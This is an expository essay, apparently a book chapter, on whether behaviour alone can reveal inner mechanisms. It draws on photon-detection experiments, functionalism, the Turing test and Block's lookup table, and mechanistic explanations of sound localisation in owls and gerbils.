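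If a person needs at least $k = 6$ photons to see a flash, and the average number absorbed is 6, the person will see 55 per cent of flashes. Halving the brightness reduces this to 8 per cent, and doubling it raises it to 98 per cent. If one photon were enough, halving the brightness would reduce 55 per cent only to 33 per cent, and doubling it would raise it to 80 per cent. The steepness of the change therefore indicates $k$, however much light is lost on the way. The observers' results fitted values of $k$ from 5 to 7.

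Later researchers revised this part of the analysis. *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors*, a history of the research, explains that the retina produces false signals even in complete darkness, and that the 1942 observers seem to have avoided reporting flashes they weren't sure of. People who are willing to guess can detect flashes with a third of the energy or less. So the value of $k$ partly reflects how cautious the observer is. The conclusion about single rods does not depend on $k$, because there were far too few photons for most of the rods involved to have caught two.

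In the late 1970s Denis Baylor, Trevor Lamb and King-Wai Yau confirmed that conclusion by drawing single toad rods into fine glass tubes and measuring the current through each rod. Very weak flashes sometimes produced a small response of standard size and sometimes none, in the proportions the Poisson distribution predicts. Recordings from monkey and mouse rods gave similar results. About once every three minutes, the monkey rods also produced a false response in the dark that looked exactly like a response to light. In 2016 Jonathan Tinsley and colleagues tested people with single photons. Over 2,420 trials, the observers chose correctly between two alternatives 51.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

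Hecht and his colleagues needed to know how densely rods are packed in the retina and how much light the eye absorbs, and they relied on the physics of light, so they did not treat the eye as a pure black box. The textbook chapter *The Experiment of Hecht, Schlaer, and Pirenne* says that the considerations behind the design cover much of what is known about perception and its underlying physiology. Sturtevant also relied on prior knowledge when he mapped the fruit fly's genes.

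### When Crick's pessimism holds

Crick's pessimism is justified when the rival theories are behaviourally equivalent, or when they differ only on inputs that an experimenter has no practical way of finding, as with the lock. He was pessimistic about complicated boxes, but complexity is not quite the right test. The counters are very simple, yet nobody can tell them apart from outside, and behavioural experiments showed that rods in the visual system, which is extremely complicated, respond to single photons.

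It is much less justified when independent knowledge has narrowed the possibilities to a few. Townsend and Nozawa could design a decisive experiment because they were comparing a few kinds of system and had worked out what each implied. Researchers can treat Crick's own example of the vase and the faces in a similar way. In 2002 David Leopold and colleagues repeatedly removed ambiguous figures from the screen for a few seconds and found that viewers tended to see the same version when the figure returned. If switches were purely random and left no trace, both versions should have been equally likely after each gap. The experiment counts against that theory without any recordings from the brain, although it doesn't show that tired cells cause the switches, because some other kind of trace might explain the result.

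There are far more possible theories of the brain than anyone has listed, so inference from behaviour works best for narrow questions. In 1942, Hecht and his colleagues could tell that a rod responds to one photon, but not how. Later recordings showed that a single altered pigment molecule reduces the current along a whole stretch of the rod, so a chemical messenger must carry the signal from the molecule to the cell's outer membrane. Biochemists identified the messenger as cyclic GMP, whose concentration falls when light strikes the rod. Hecht's observers would have had the same thresholds with any other chemical that acted as quickly and reliably.

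## Why many philosophers set the brain's details aside

Functionalists extend the point about a rod's chemical messenger to the whole mind. They hold that a state is a pain or a belief because of its causal role among inputs, outputs and other mental states, whatever it is made of. From the 1960s, this view gave many philosophers and cognitive psychologists a reason to leave the study of neurons to others. Skinner could not have used this reason, because functionalists think that inner states exist and explain behaviour.

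Functionalists define all mental states together, by how they lead to one another and to behaviour. This approach avoids the logical behaviourists' difficulty with belief and desire.

### Putnam's machine tables

Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, a paper first published in 1967, proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, described organisms as machines like Moore's, except that chance can affect what they do next. A machine table lists, for every combination of state and sensory input, how likely each movement and each next state is. A very simple animal might have this one:

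| State now | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no damage | walks | 1 |
| 1 | damage | pulls away | 2 |
| 2 | no damage | limps | 2 (probability 0.9) or 1 (probability 0.1) |
| 2 | damage | pulls away | 2 |

State 2 is whatever state results from damage, makes the animal limp, and lasts about ten steps on average if no more damage occurs. Nothing here specifies what that state is physically, so nerve cells or relays could play this role. Putnam remarked that even a body with a soul could have a machine table.

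By Putnam's account, the animal in the table is too simple to feel pain. He thought a creature that feels pain must also have preferences, learn from experience, and have sensors that normally signal damage. Such a creature is in pain when it receives those signals, which it strongly prefers to avoid. He added a condition so that a swarm of bees would not count as one creature in pain.

Putnam mainly argued that the rival theory, which says that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain, requires too much. Its supporters would have to find a single state that occurs in mammals, reptiles, octopuses and any extraterrestrials that feel pain, and that could not occur in a creature incapable of pain. Putnam admitted that such a state might exist, since octopuses and mammals separately evolved very similar eyes. But the theory covers every mental state, so it would fail if just one, such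 as hunger, differed physically between an octopus and a mammal. Functional similarity is more likely, because people would not call an animal thirsty unless it tended to seek water and stopped after drinking enough.

The claim that physically different systems can produce one kind of mental state is known as multiple realisability.

### Fodor's special sciences

In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument to every science other than physics, which he called the special sciences. One of his examples was Gresham's law in economics, often summarised as "bad money drives out good". If two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people hoard that one and spend the other. People have paid with shells, coins, banknotes and cheques, so a physicist restating a general law about payments would need a very long list of physical events joined by "or".

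Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, set out the reasoning formally in order to criticise it. Suppose that a law of psychology says that whatever has property $P$ will come to have property $Q$. The possible physical forms of $P$ are $A_1, \dots, A_n$, those of $Q$ are $B_1, \dots, B_n$, and physical laws lead from each $A_i$ to the corresponding $B_i$. It follows that

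$$(A_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } A_n) \rightarrow (B_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } B_n),$$

and anyone who knows which physical states count as $P$ and $Q$ can then derive the psychological law. Fodor accepted the derivation but denied that it reduces psychology to physics. He thought that laws have to connect natural kinds, and that a list of physically unrelated things is not a kind. Psychologists could therefore look for laws of their own without waiting for neuroscientists, even if every mental event is also a physical one.

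### Marr's three levels

David Marr set out the most influential version of this division of labour in *Vision*, published in 1982 after his death. He distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system, and illustrated them with a cash register.

- **Computational theory** concerns what the system computes and why. A cash register adds prices. Marr explained that addition suits the task because buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for them in two piles should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. Multiplication would charge £1 for two items at £1 each.
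- **Representation and algorithm** concerns how the system encodes its inputs and outputs and what steps it takes. The register might use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry any ten to the next column. With binary digits it would need different rules.
- **Implementation** concerns the physical parts. In an old register, toothed wheels might carry out the algorithm, and in a newer one transistors would do it. A child with a pencil can follow the same steps.

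Marr compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers. But he didn't think neurons were irrelevant, and he explained the afterimage of a bright light mainly by the physiology of the eye. He thought the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to switch between two orientations, needed explaining at more than one level. Part of the explanation might be a network of neurons with two stable states, but it also has to include the fact that the drawing has two sensible three-dimensional interpretations.

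Researchers can therefore study what vision is for without recording from neurons. Finding the algorithm vision uses is harder because different algorithms can give the same answers. The properties of neurons help rule some of them out.

### Are neurons irrelevant?

In a later paper, Putnam argued that physical details can make an explanation worse. He imagined a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A 15/16-inch cube fits through the square hole but not the round one, because its face measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. Describing every atom in the cube and the board would add much irrelevant information and apply only to that cube and board.

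Sober replied that an explanation with more detail than someone wants is still an explanation. Smoking causes lung cancer, but it does so through particular substances in the smoke, and these might differ between brands. Suppose there are two, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and each smoker $P$ inhales only one of them. If they lead to cancer $Q$ with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the overall probability is an average:

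$$\Pr(Q\mid P) = p_1\Pr(A_1\mid P) + p_2\Pr(A_2\mid P).$$

For example, if three quarters of smokers inhale $A_1$, with a 10 per cent risk, and the rest inhale $A_2$, with a 30 per cent risk, the overall risk is 15 per cent. If half inhale each, it rises to 20 per cent, although neither substance has become more dangerous. A researcher who knows only the general law can't explain the increase or tell which smokers are at greater risk, so multiple realisability makes the physical details more useful here.

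Sober also questioned the claim that laws can't contain "or". The law that water at a given pressure boils above 100 °C applies at 101 °C or 102 °C or any higher temperature. Fodor could answer that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, while the physical forms of a mental state may work quite differently from one another. Sober accepted this difference but saw no reason why it should keep a list of alternatives out of a law.

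He concluded that general and detailed explanations have different virtues, and that choosing between them is a matter of taste. That seems too permissive, because the right amount of detail usually depends on the question, as it did with the city's chimneys.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, also writing in 1999, questioned how common multiple realisation is. They argued that philosophers sort mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Philosophers count an octopus and a person as sharing the mental state of hunger because both look for food, despite large differences in how they behave, but count their brain states as different because their anatomy differs. If philosophers sorted both kinds of state coarsely, the octopus and the person might share a kind of brain state too, and if they sorted both finely, the two would no longer share a mental state. Neuroscientists treat corresponding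 areas of monkey and human brains as the same kind of area, although no two brains match cell for cell, and have learned much about human vision this way.

This weakens Putnam's example, but multiple realisation does seem to occur, even within one species. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a small circuit of neurons that controls part of a lobster's stomach. Hundreds of thousands produced a rhythm like the real one, though their connections and cell properties differed widely. In 2012 Marder's laboratory warmed the corresponding circuit in crabs. The rhythms were similar at ordinary temperatures, but at high temperatures they broke down in ways that varied from animal to animal. A biologist can ignore much of this variation when describing the normal rhythm, but not when predicting how heat will affect a particular crab.

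Patricia Churchland argued in 1986 that top-down studies of the mind and bottom-up studies of the brain should develop together and correct each other. She objected to philosophers who agreed that the mind is the brain but still treated neuroscience as irrelevant to psychology. One reason to agree with her is that current psychology may have sorted mental states wrongly. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could not form lasting memories of events, but when Brenda Milner had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, he improved over several days without remembering that he had done it before. Anyone who had defined memory by a single role would have had to revise the definition. The evidence came from his behaviour, but it took brain damage to separate remembering events from learning a skill so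 clearly.

The textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* gives functional analysis priority and argues that neuroscientists should support it instead of reducing thinking to brain operations. Churchland's proposal is compatible with this as long as psychologists are willing to revise their analyses when findings about the brain give them reason to.

### Malicki's theorem

Functionalists think that mental states are more than tendencies to behave. In *A Formal Analysis of the Concept of Behavioral Individuation of Mental States*, Malicki (2021) examined whether Putnam's framework is enough to show this. The analysis uses Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. The machine's internal state and the symbol it is reading determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. An observer sees the tape and the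 machine's position on it, but not its internal state.

Two states of a Turing machine are behaviourally equivalent if, for every tape and starting position, an observer would see the same thing whichever state the machine started in. Malicki proved that every Turing machine $T$ has a behaviourally equivalent machine $T'$ in which no two states are equivalent. So for any two states of $T'$, there is some tape and starting position for which an observer would see a difference.

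Suppose $T$ has two equivalent states, called hope and expectation. Malicki takes a transition that leads to hope and redirects it to expectation. This doesn't change the machine's behaviour, because it would behave the same way from either state. Once no transition leads to hope, hope can be removed. To avoid redirecting transitions back and forth, Malicki ranks the states and always redirects to the higher-ranked one. There are finitely many states and transitions, so the process must end. Moore's method for reducing a modulo-4 counter to a modulo-2 counter works on much the same principle.

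If $T$ is the correct model of someone's mind, $T'$ would produce all the same behaviour, and an observer could in principle identify each state of $T'$ from behaviour alone. Malicki argues that machine functionalism, which identifies mental states with the states of such a machine, therefore gives no grounds for preferring $T$. The theory alone does not rule out the reduction of mental states to behavioural ones that Putnam had hoped to avoid.

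The theorem does not show that anyone's brain works like $T'$. A person might have both hope and expectation, just as the modulo-4 counter has more states than its behaviour requires. The theorem also does not provide a practical test, because the tape that separates two states might be as hard to find as a lock's combination.

What the tape stands for also matters. If it represents a person's surroundings, then reading it is observing behaviour. But Fodor thought the mind works on representations stored inside it, which would put much of the tape in the person's head. Malicki acknowledges that in that case the theorem identifies states by what they do to representations, which an outside observer can't see.

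A functionalist can avoid the conclusion by requiring each state in the model to correspond to a real physical state that causes the next one. Malicki thinks nobody has made this requirement precise enough, and Putnam himself noted that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. But someone would have to examine the brain to find out whether a person meets such a requirement. Functionalists may be right that neurons don't define hope, but neuroscientists would still have to determine whether a person has one state or two.

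### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes Turing's prediction that by the end of the century an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Turing thought that a machine that passed should count as thinking, but that one that failed might still be thinking in an unfamiliar way.

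The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that the programs entered in an annual competition came nowhere near this standard by the end of the twentieth century. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute tests picked GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to adopt a human persona, as the human 73 per cent of the time.

Philosophers disagree about what passing the Turing test would prove. Shieber compares two views of intelligence. On one, intelligence is like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a child who coughs to get out of school may not be ill. On the other, it is like fluency in Italian. If Pietro had just talked with someone for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say he was only pretending to be fluent.

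### Block's table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block tried to show that behaviour can never be enough to establish intelligence. Block first strengthened the Turing test by requiring a machine to be able to reply sensibly to anything a judge might type, not just to what one judge happens to type. Block then imagined programmers writing down every possible hour-long conversation in which one side talks sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

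Block said that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had done all the thinking. A judge could not identify it by its reaction times either. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that a judge might ask for 347 + 702 and then 40,803 divided by 203, and would expect Aunt Bertha to take longer over the division. The table would therefore have to include a suitable delay for each character.

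Block supported the verdict with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones plays black on one board and white on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. Anyone who saw only one board would overestimate his ability. Block claimed only that some ways of producing replies, such as looking them up, do not count as intelligence, and would still call Martians intelligent if their mental processes were quite different from those of humans.

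### Could the machine exist?

A table of replies would have to be absurdly large. With 26 letters and a space, the number of possible strings of 100 characters is

$$27^{100} \approx 10^{143}.$$

Most of the strings a judge could type are gibberish, but the machine must have a sensible reply to those too. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Even with one entry per atom, the table would be too small once the judge had typed 56 characters, which takes about eleven seconds at five characters a second. Leaving out the gibberish helps only a little. If each letter of ordinary English adds about one bit of information, as Claude Shannon estimated, the limit is about 266 characters, or less than a minute of typing.

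Block considered a similar calculation. If there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are $10^{1500}$ possible conversations. Block noted that a branching version of the machine, with one stored reply to each remark, would avoid much of the duplication. If the judge types half the sentences, this version would still need about $10^{750}$ branches.

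Daniel Dennett concluded that the imaginary table should not make anyone doubt the test. No such machine could exist, so anything that holds a long, sensible conversation must produce its replies some other way. He therefore suggested to Block that intelligence is the ability to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which each further step multiplies the resources required.

Block answered that behaviourists had offered a definition of intelligence, and that a single logically possible counterexample refutes a definition, even if the counterexample is physically impossible. Dennett had also conceded the main point, because his amendment placed a condition on what happens inside the machine. Block added that people might not satisfy this condition, since human brains may only postpone a combinatorial explosion long enough to get by.

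Block is right about the definition, but his point does little to weaken conversation as evidence. Shieber grants that the machine is logically possible but argues that, given very weak assumptions about what is physically possible, passing the test can still be statistical proof that a machine has a general capacity to reply. Shieber's later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), calculates how long a test such a machine could pass. Language models fit on ordinary computer disks, so they can't contain Block's table and must produce most of their replies by a more compact method.

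Ruling out the table still leaves other shallow methods. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. It fooled some people briefly, though rarely anyone who set out to test it. Detecting such tricks takes longer and more searching conversations, but it doesn't require reading the program.

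McDermott questions whether even the table would be unintelligent. Suppose cognitive scientists had a program that modelled a human mind, and an automatic procedure converted it into a table by working out its reply to every possible conversation. McDermott argues that the table might be just an optimised version of the program, as intelligent as the original but able to converse for only an hour. But all the reasoning would have happened while the table was being prepared, and the machine would only look up the results during the conversation. Block held that even a table that arose by accident would be unintelligent, because its processing is so simple.

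A functionalist can agree with Block about the table, since it lacks the network of beliefs and desires that functionalists require. Block raised a different objection to functionalism in an earlier paper, imagining an army of people controlling a robot, with each person carrying out one entry in a machine table that describes a human being. The robot would have the right functional organisation, but Block thought it might have no mind. William Lycan replied that the molecules bouncing around inside a brain would not look like a mind either to someone shrunk to their size. Block accepted that such intuitions are easy to manipulate and devised a version with only one person inside the robot.

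Block relied less on intuition in the case of the table, and argued that it was unintelligent because its processing lacked "richness". He thought this richness might be related to general principles of learning and problem solving, but could not say exactly what it was.

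## How a mechanistic explanation is built and tested

Neuroscientists can often say more about the processing behind simple abilities than Block could about intelligence. They identify the parts responsible, find out what each part does, and show how the parts work together. Since the 1990s, a group of philosophers, often called the new mechanists, have tried to define what this kind of explanation requires.

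### Three definitions

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define a mechanism as entities and activities that are "productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are things such as cells and molecules, and activities are what they do, such as binding, bending and diffusing. One of their examples is how an electrical signal changes the voltage at the end of a nerve fibre. At rest, the inside of the fibre is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. The fibre's membrane contains proteins called sodium channels, which have positively charged coils. An arriving signal makes the inside less negative, which pushes the coils outwards and turns them. This opens a pore, and sodium ions flow in until the inside is positive. An explanation with only an arrow from "signal arrives" to "sodium enters" would be incomplete,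 because the arrow does not name an activity.

In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. In the heart, the chambers contract and relax and the valves stop blood from flowing backwards, and these operations have to happen at the right time. They prefer "operation" to "activity" because an operation usually involves one part acting on another, as the chambers act on the blood. They also worry that defining mechanisms by their starting and finishing conditions encourages people to think of them as simple chains, although the heart constantly responds to the rest of the circulation.

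Many philosophers now use the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), which requires only organised parts that are together responsible for a phenomenon. It does not require regularity, so the chain of events that sank a particular ship can count as a mechanism. Nor does it require a function, so the erosion of a riverbank can also count.

All three definitions require organisation. A heart's weight is the sum of its parts' weights, but the heart pumps only if those parts are in the right places and act in the right order. A mechanism is also always a mechanism for something. The heart makes a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, and an explanation of the noise would need to describe the valves closing but could ignore most of the heart's chemistry.

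### From two ears to a direction

People can tell roughly where a sound is coming from with their eyes shut. Explaining this begins with fixing the phenomenon, which means stating exactly what the mechanism is supposed to do. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first. If the source is far away and at an angle $\theta$ from straight ahead, the sound has to travel an extra distance $d\sin\theta$ to reach the other ear, where $d$ is the distance between the ears. Dividing by the speed of sound $c$ gives the delay:

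$$\Delta t = \frac{d}{c}\sin\theta.$$

For $d = 0.18$ metres and $c = 343$ metres per second, the delays are:

| Angle from straight ahead | Delay in microseconds |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0 |
| 10° | 91 |
| 30° | 262 |
| 80° | 517 |
| 90° | 525 |

The formula ignores the head, which sound has to bend around. For a solid sphere of the same width, the longest delay would be about 675 microseconds. Under good conditions people can detect a difference of about 10 microseconds, although a nerve impulse lasts about 1,000. The table also helps explain why people locate sounds in front of them more accurately than sounds at the side. Moving a source from 0° to 10° changes the delay by 91 microseconds, but moving it from 80° to 90° changes it by only 8.

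Experimenters can check that listeners use the delay by playing the same sound to both ears through headphones and delaying it slightly in one ear. The sound then seems to come from the side where it arrives first. In 1981 Andrew Moiseff and Masakazu Konishi put earphones on barn owls and found that the delay controlled how far the birds turned their heads to the side. Animals also use differences in loudness, so experimenters studying timing have to keep the loudness equal in both ears.

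In 1948 the American psychologist Lloyd Jeffress suggested how a brain might turn the delay into a direction. He proposed two kinds of part, each with its own activity. Nerve fibres carry signals from the ears and delay them along the way, and a row of neurons detects coincidences, each neuron firing most when signals from both ears reach it together. Jeffress organised these parts so that fibres from the two ears run along the row from opposite ends.

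Suppose the row has length $L$ and signals travel along it at speed $v$. A signal from the left ear reaches a neuron at position $x$ after a time $x/v$, and one from the right ear takes $(L-x)/v$. If the sound reached the right ear later by $\Delta t$, the signals meet where

$$\frac{x}{v} = \Delta t + \frac{L-x}{v}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{L}{2} + \frac{v\,\Delta t}{2}.$$

A sound from straight ahead therefore produces the most activity in the middle of the row. If signals travel at 5 metres per second, a delay of 525 microseconds moves the meeting point by 1.3 millimetres. The row acts as a map, because the position of the most active neuron indicates the direction of the sound.

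Jeffress had described how a brain could locate sounds, but had not shown that any brain does it this way. Mechanists call this a how-possibly model. Headphone experiments alone could not confirm it, because other mechanisms could produce the same responses.

### Changing the part and engaging the whole

A neuroscientist who finds neurons that look like Jeffress's detectors still has to show that they belong to the mechanism. In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a two-way test. A component of a system is part of the mechanism if both changing its activity changes what the whole system does and engaging the whole system changes the component's activity.

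Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, illustrate the test with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which moves backwards when something touches its head. An experimenter who suspects that a certain touch neuron is involved can do three things:

- silence the neuron, touch the worm's head, and see whether it still backs away;
- stimulate the neuron without touching the head, and see whether the worm backs away;
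- touch the head, and see whether the neuron fires as the worm backs away.

The first two experiments change the part and the third engages the whole. Neither kind is enough alone, because stopping a person's heart would also stop them from locating sounds, and a neuron might fire during the behaviour without contributing to it.

The main objection concerns the third experiment. Craver borrowed his idea of an intervention from the philosopher James Woodward, who requires that an intervention on a cause not change the effect by any other route. But the neuron's firing is part of the worm's response to touch, so an intervention that produces the whole response changes both at once. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed". Michael Baumgartner and others concluded that Craver's test was incoherent because it treated a whole as a cause of its own parts. David Lewis had mocked a similar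 idea by pointing out that saying a whole sentence does not cause someone to say the first half of it.

Craver and colleagues replied by describing the experiments differently. The experimenter intervenes on the touch, which comes before the neuron fires, and observes the backward movement, which comes after. All three experiments therefore test ordinary causes in a chain from the touch through the neuron to the movement. A neuron that passes them lies causally between the touch and the movement.

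They also required that the part do the same thing in all the experiments. For example, overstimulating the touch neuron can kill it, but brushing the worm's head with a hair never does, so the neuron's death is not evidence of how the worm normally responds to touch.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that the revision keeps the spirit of the original test while removing its confusion. The disagreement matters little to experimenters, who can run the same three experiments whichever side is right. A more practical limitation is that a real part of the mechanism can fail the test. If another neuron takes over when the first is silenced, the worm may back away as usual.

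### Owls and gerbils

In 1990 Catherine Carr and Konishi described the circuit in barn owls. They recorded in the nucleus laminaris, the first place in the owl's brain where signals from the two ears meet. The fibres carrying each ear's signals enter it from opposite sides, and the signals arrive later at neurons further along the fibres. The neurons respond most when signals from both ears arrive together. This arrangement is very close to what Jeffress proposed in 1948.

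Carr and Konishi played sounds and recorded how the parts responded. Other researchers intervened further along the same pathway. In 1993 Hermann Wagner damaged small areas of a map of directions, and the owls became worse at turning towards sounds from the corresponding directions. Sascha du Lac and Eric Knudsen had already shown that electrical stimulation of the optic tectum, which receives signals from this map, makes an owl turn its head in a direction that depends on the site stimulated. These experiments support the claim that owls use the map, but they do not test the delay lines earlier in the pathway.

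Many researchers expected to find the same arrangement in mammals. In Jeffress's model, the neurons that respond to each pitch should together cover all the delays the animal normally encounters. In 2001 David McAlpine, Dan Jiang and Alan Palmer reported that guinea pigs do not fit the model. The delay that made a neuron fire most depended on the pitch it responded to and was typically about an eighth of a cycle, or 250 microseconds at 500 hertz and 500 microseconds at 250 hertz. Many of these delays were too long for a guinea pig's small head to produce. But the neurons' firing changed most steeply for sounds from near the middle, so it still carried precise information about direction.

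McAlpine and colleagues suggested that the brain compares the activity of two broad groups of neurons, one on each side. A simple version shows how this could work. At frequency $f$, let the activity of the groups be

$$A = 1 + \cos\!\left(2\pi f\Delta t - \frac{\pi}{4}\right), \qquad B = 1 + \cos\!\left(2\pi f\Delta t + \frac{\pi}{4}\right).$$

The shifts of $\pi/4$ represent an eighth of a cycle. Subtracting gives

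$$A - B = \sqrt{2}\,\sin(2\pi f\Delta t).$$

At 500 hertz, the difference is 0 for a sound straight ahead, 0.27 for a delay of 60 microseconds and 0.52 for 120 microseconds. The brain could therefore work out a sound's direction without a separate neuron for each direction.

In 2002 Antje Brand, Benedikt Grothe and colleagues investigated what sets the neurons' preferred delays. They recorded from the medial superior olive, the mammalian counterpart of the owl's nucleus laminaris, in gerbils, whose heads produce delays of up to about 120 microseconds. Neurons there receive both excitatory and inhibitory signals. When the researchers blocked the inhibition with strychnine, the preferred delays moved to around zero. Strychnine does not shorten nerve fibres, so fibre length alone could not explain the original delays. The researchers concluded that precisely timed inhibition had set them.

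The two proposals give these predictions:

| Experiment | Delay lines and a map | Two groups and timed inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the sound in one earphone | Apparent direction moves | Apparent direction moves |
| Record preferred delays at one pitch | Spread over the natural range | Mostly near or beyond its edges |
| Block inhibition | Preferred delays stay the same | Preferred delays move towards zero |

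Craver's two-way test cannot distinguish between the two proposals either, because in both, the neurons respond to sounds and help locate them. Passing the test shows that something is a working part, but not what it does. To find that out, researchers had to measure the delays and change one suspected source of them.

Even the drug experiment has not settled what causes the delay in gerbils, because blocking inhibition changes how readily a neuron fires as well as the timing of its inputs. In 2015 Tom Franken and colleagues recorded from inside these neurons in living gerbils and concluded that the delay arises largely from the cell's own electrical properties as it combines its inputs.

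Researchers also disagree about how mammals read the activity of these neurons. William Jenkins and Bruce Masterton found in 1982 that damage above the olive on one side of a cat's brain mainly impairs its ability to locate sounds from the opposite side. If cats located sounds by comparing the two sides of the brain, such damage should affect their ability to locate sounds from both directions. Nicol Harper and McAlpine calculated in 2004 that two groups of neurons are best for small heads and low pitches, while a spread of preferred delays is better for larger heads and higher pitches. Nobody has made comparable recordings from single neurons in people, so it is unclear which arrangement humans use.

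### Are psychological explanations unfinished?

A psychologist might say that listeners locate a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear and converting the difference into a direction. This is a functional analysis, which explains an ability by dividing it into simpler ones. This analysis seems true of both owls and gerbils, although their brains probably make the comparison differently.

In 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver argued that functional analyses are sketches of mechanisms. A sketch has gaps that nobody can yet fill, often covered by a word such as "compares" or "activates". Mechanists distinguish sketches from schemas, which leave out details that scientists could supply. For instance, biologists who write "DNA → RNA → protein" can describe the steps behind each arrow. Piccinini and Craver saw some use for sketches, but they argued that if a mind really goes through certain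 steps, something in the brain must carry them out, so discoveries about the brain can show that an analysis is wrong.

Daniel Weiskopf replied in the same year that a psychological model can be a complete explanation. He argued that the components of a good model need not match distinct parts of the brain, because a single psychological process may be spread over many areas that also do other things. He added that a model might even include something impossible, such as the special links in John Hummel and Irving Biederman's model of object recognition, which make units fire in step with no delay. No nerve fibre could do this, but Weiskopf thought the rest of the model could still explain how people recognise objects.

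Mechanists do not require a mechanism, or any of its parts, to be in one place, so Weiskopf's point about scattered processes does little to weaken their position. Piccinini and Craver are also right that fitting the behaviour is not enough, since a serial and a parallel model can predict the same response times. But a better behavioural experiment can sometimes decide between such models, as Townsend and Nozawa showed. Psychologists therefore have to care about what happens inside people, but they can sometimes find out without recording from neurons.

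An explanation's purpose also matters. The psychologist's account of hearing, together with the formula for the delay, explains why people are worse at locating sounds to the side, but not why strychnine changes which delays a gerbil's neurons respond to most strongly.

### Which details matter

If adding details about the brain can improve an explanation, mechanists need a way to decide which details to add. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that they have not provided one. Franklin-Hall's example is a neuron that receives a signalling chemical, or neurotransmitter, at one end and then releases neurotransmitter from the other. In the standard explanation, the neurotransmitter binds to channels in the membrane and sodium enters. A wave of channel openings then travels along the neuron to the far end, where calcium enters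 and causes the release.

Franklin-Hall compares this explanation with three bad ones. One replaces an early step with a slight vibration of the membrane, which always accompanies the binding but has no effect on the release. Another divides the neuron into four large chunks, in which each changes the state of the next. A third describes every atom.

An account of causation can exclude the vibration, but the quarter-neurons are harder to exclude. Changing one of them can change what the neuron releases, and exposing the neuron to neurotransmitter changes each of them, so they pass Craver's two-way test. Mechanists could say that an explanation should use the parts that scientists use, but Franklin-Hall objects that this only describes scientific practice and does not explain why it is good. Anyone who thinks that an explanation improves by going down one level also has to say why it would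 not improve further by going down several more, to atoms.

Craver and David Kaplan replied in 2020 to critics who thought mechanists always wanted more detail. They said that an explanation of how something works must include some details of its internal causes, but only relevant ones, and can omit many of those. A complete account would contain everything relevant to the phenomenon and nothing else. This is a good answer to the charge that mechanists value detail for its own sake, but it does not explain what is wrong with quarter-neurons, which are also relevant to the release.

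A better objection to the quarter-neurons is that they barely help us predict the effects of particular changes. The standard explanation implies that removing calcium from the fluid around the far end will stop the release, even though the electrical signal still gets there. Nobody could work this out from a model that includes only four chunks and their states.

By itself, this reasoning would favour describing every atom, since that would cover even more changes. Woodward answers that knowing a coarse fact can make finer facts irrelevant. For example, the time a signal takes to travel along an owl's nerve fibre depends on the fibre's length, thickness and insulation. A researcher who knows the time does not need these details to predict where the signals from the two ears will meet, but would need them to predict the effects of a disease that destroys the insulation. Franklin-Hall is right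 that mechanists have no general rule for choosing parts, but the choice is not arbitrary once they have specified which changes they want to understand.

### When an outside cause is enough

Woodward's account also gives the best case for sometimes stopping at the black box. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* sets it out, one variable causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second. To explain an outcome, one needs a relation that continues to hold under at least some interventions and shows how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. One example is Hooke's law, which says that the force with which a spring pulls back is proportional to how far someone has stretched it:

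$$F = -kX.$$

Hooke's law fails if someone stretches a spring too far, but within that limit it explains why the spring pulls harder today than yesterday. The explanation makes no reference to the atoms in the metal.

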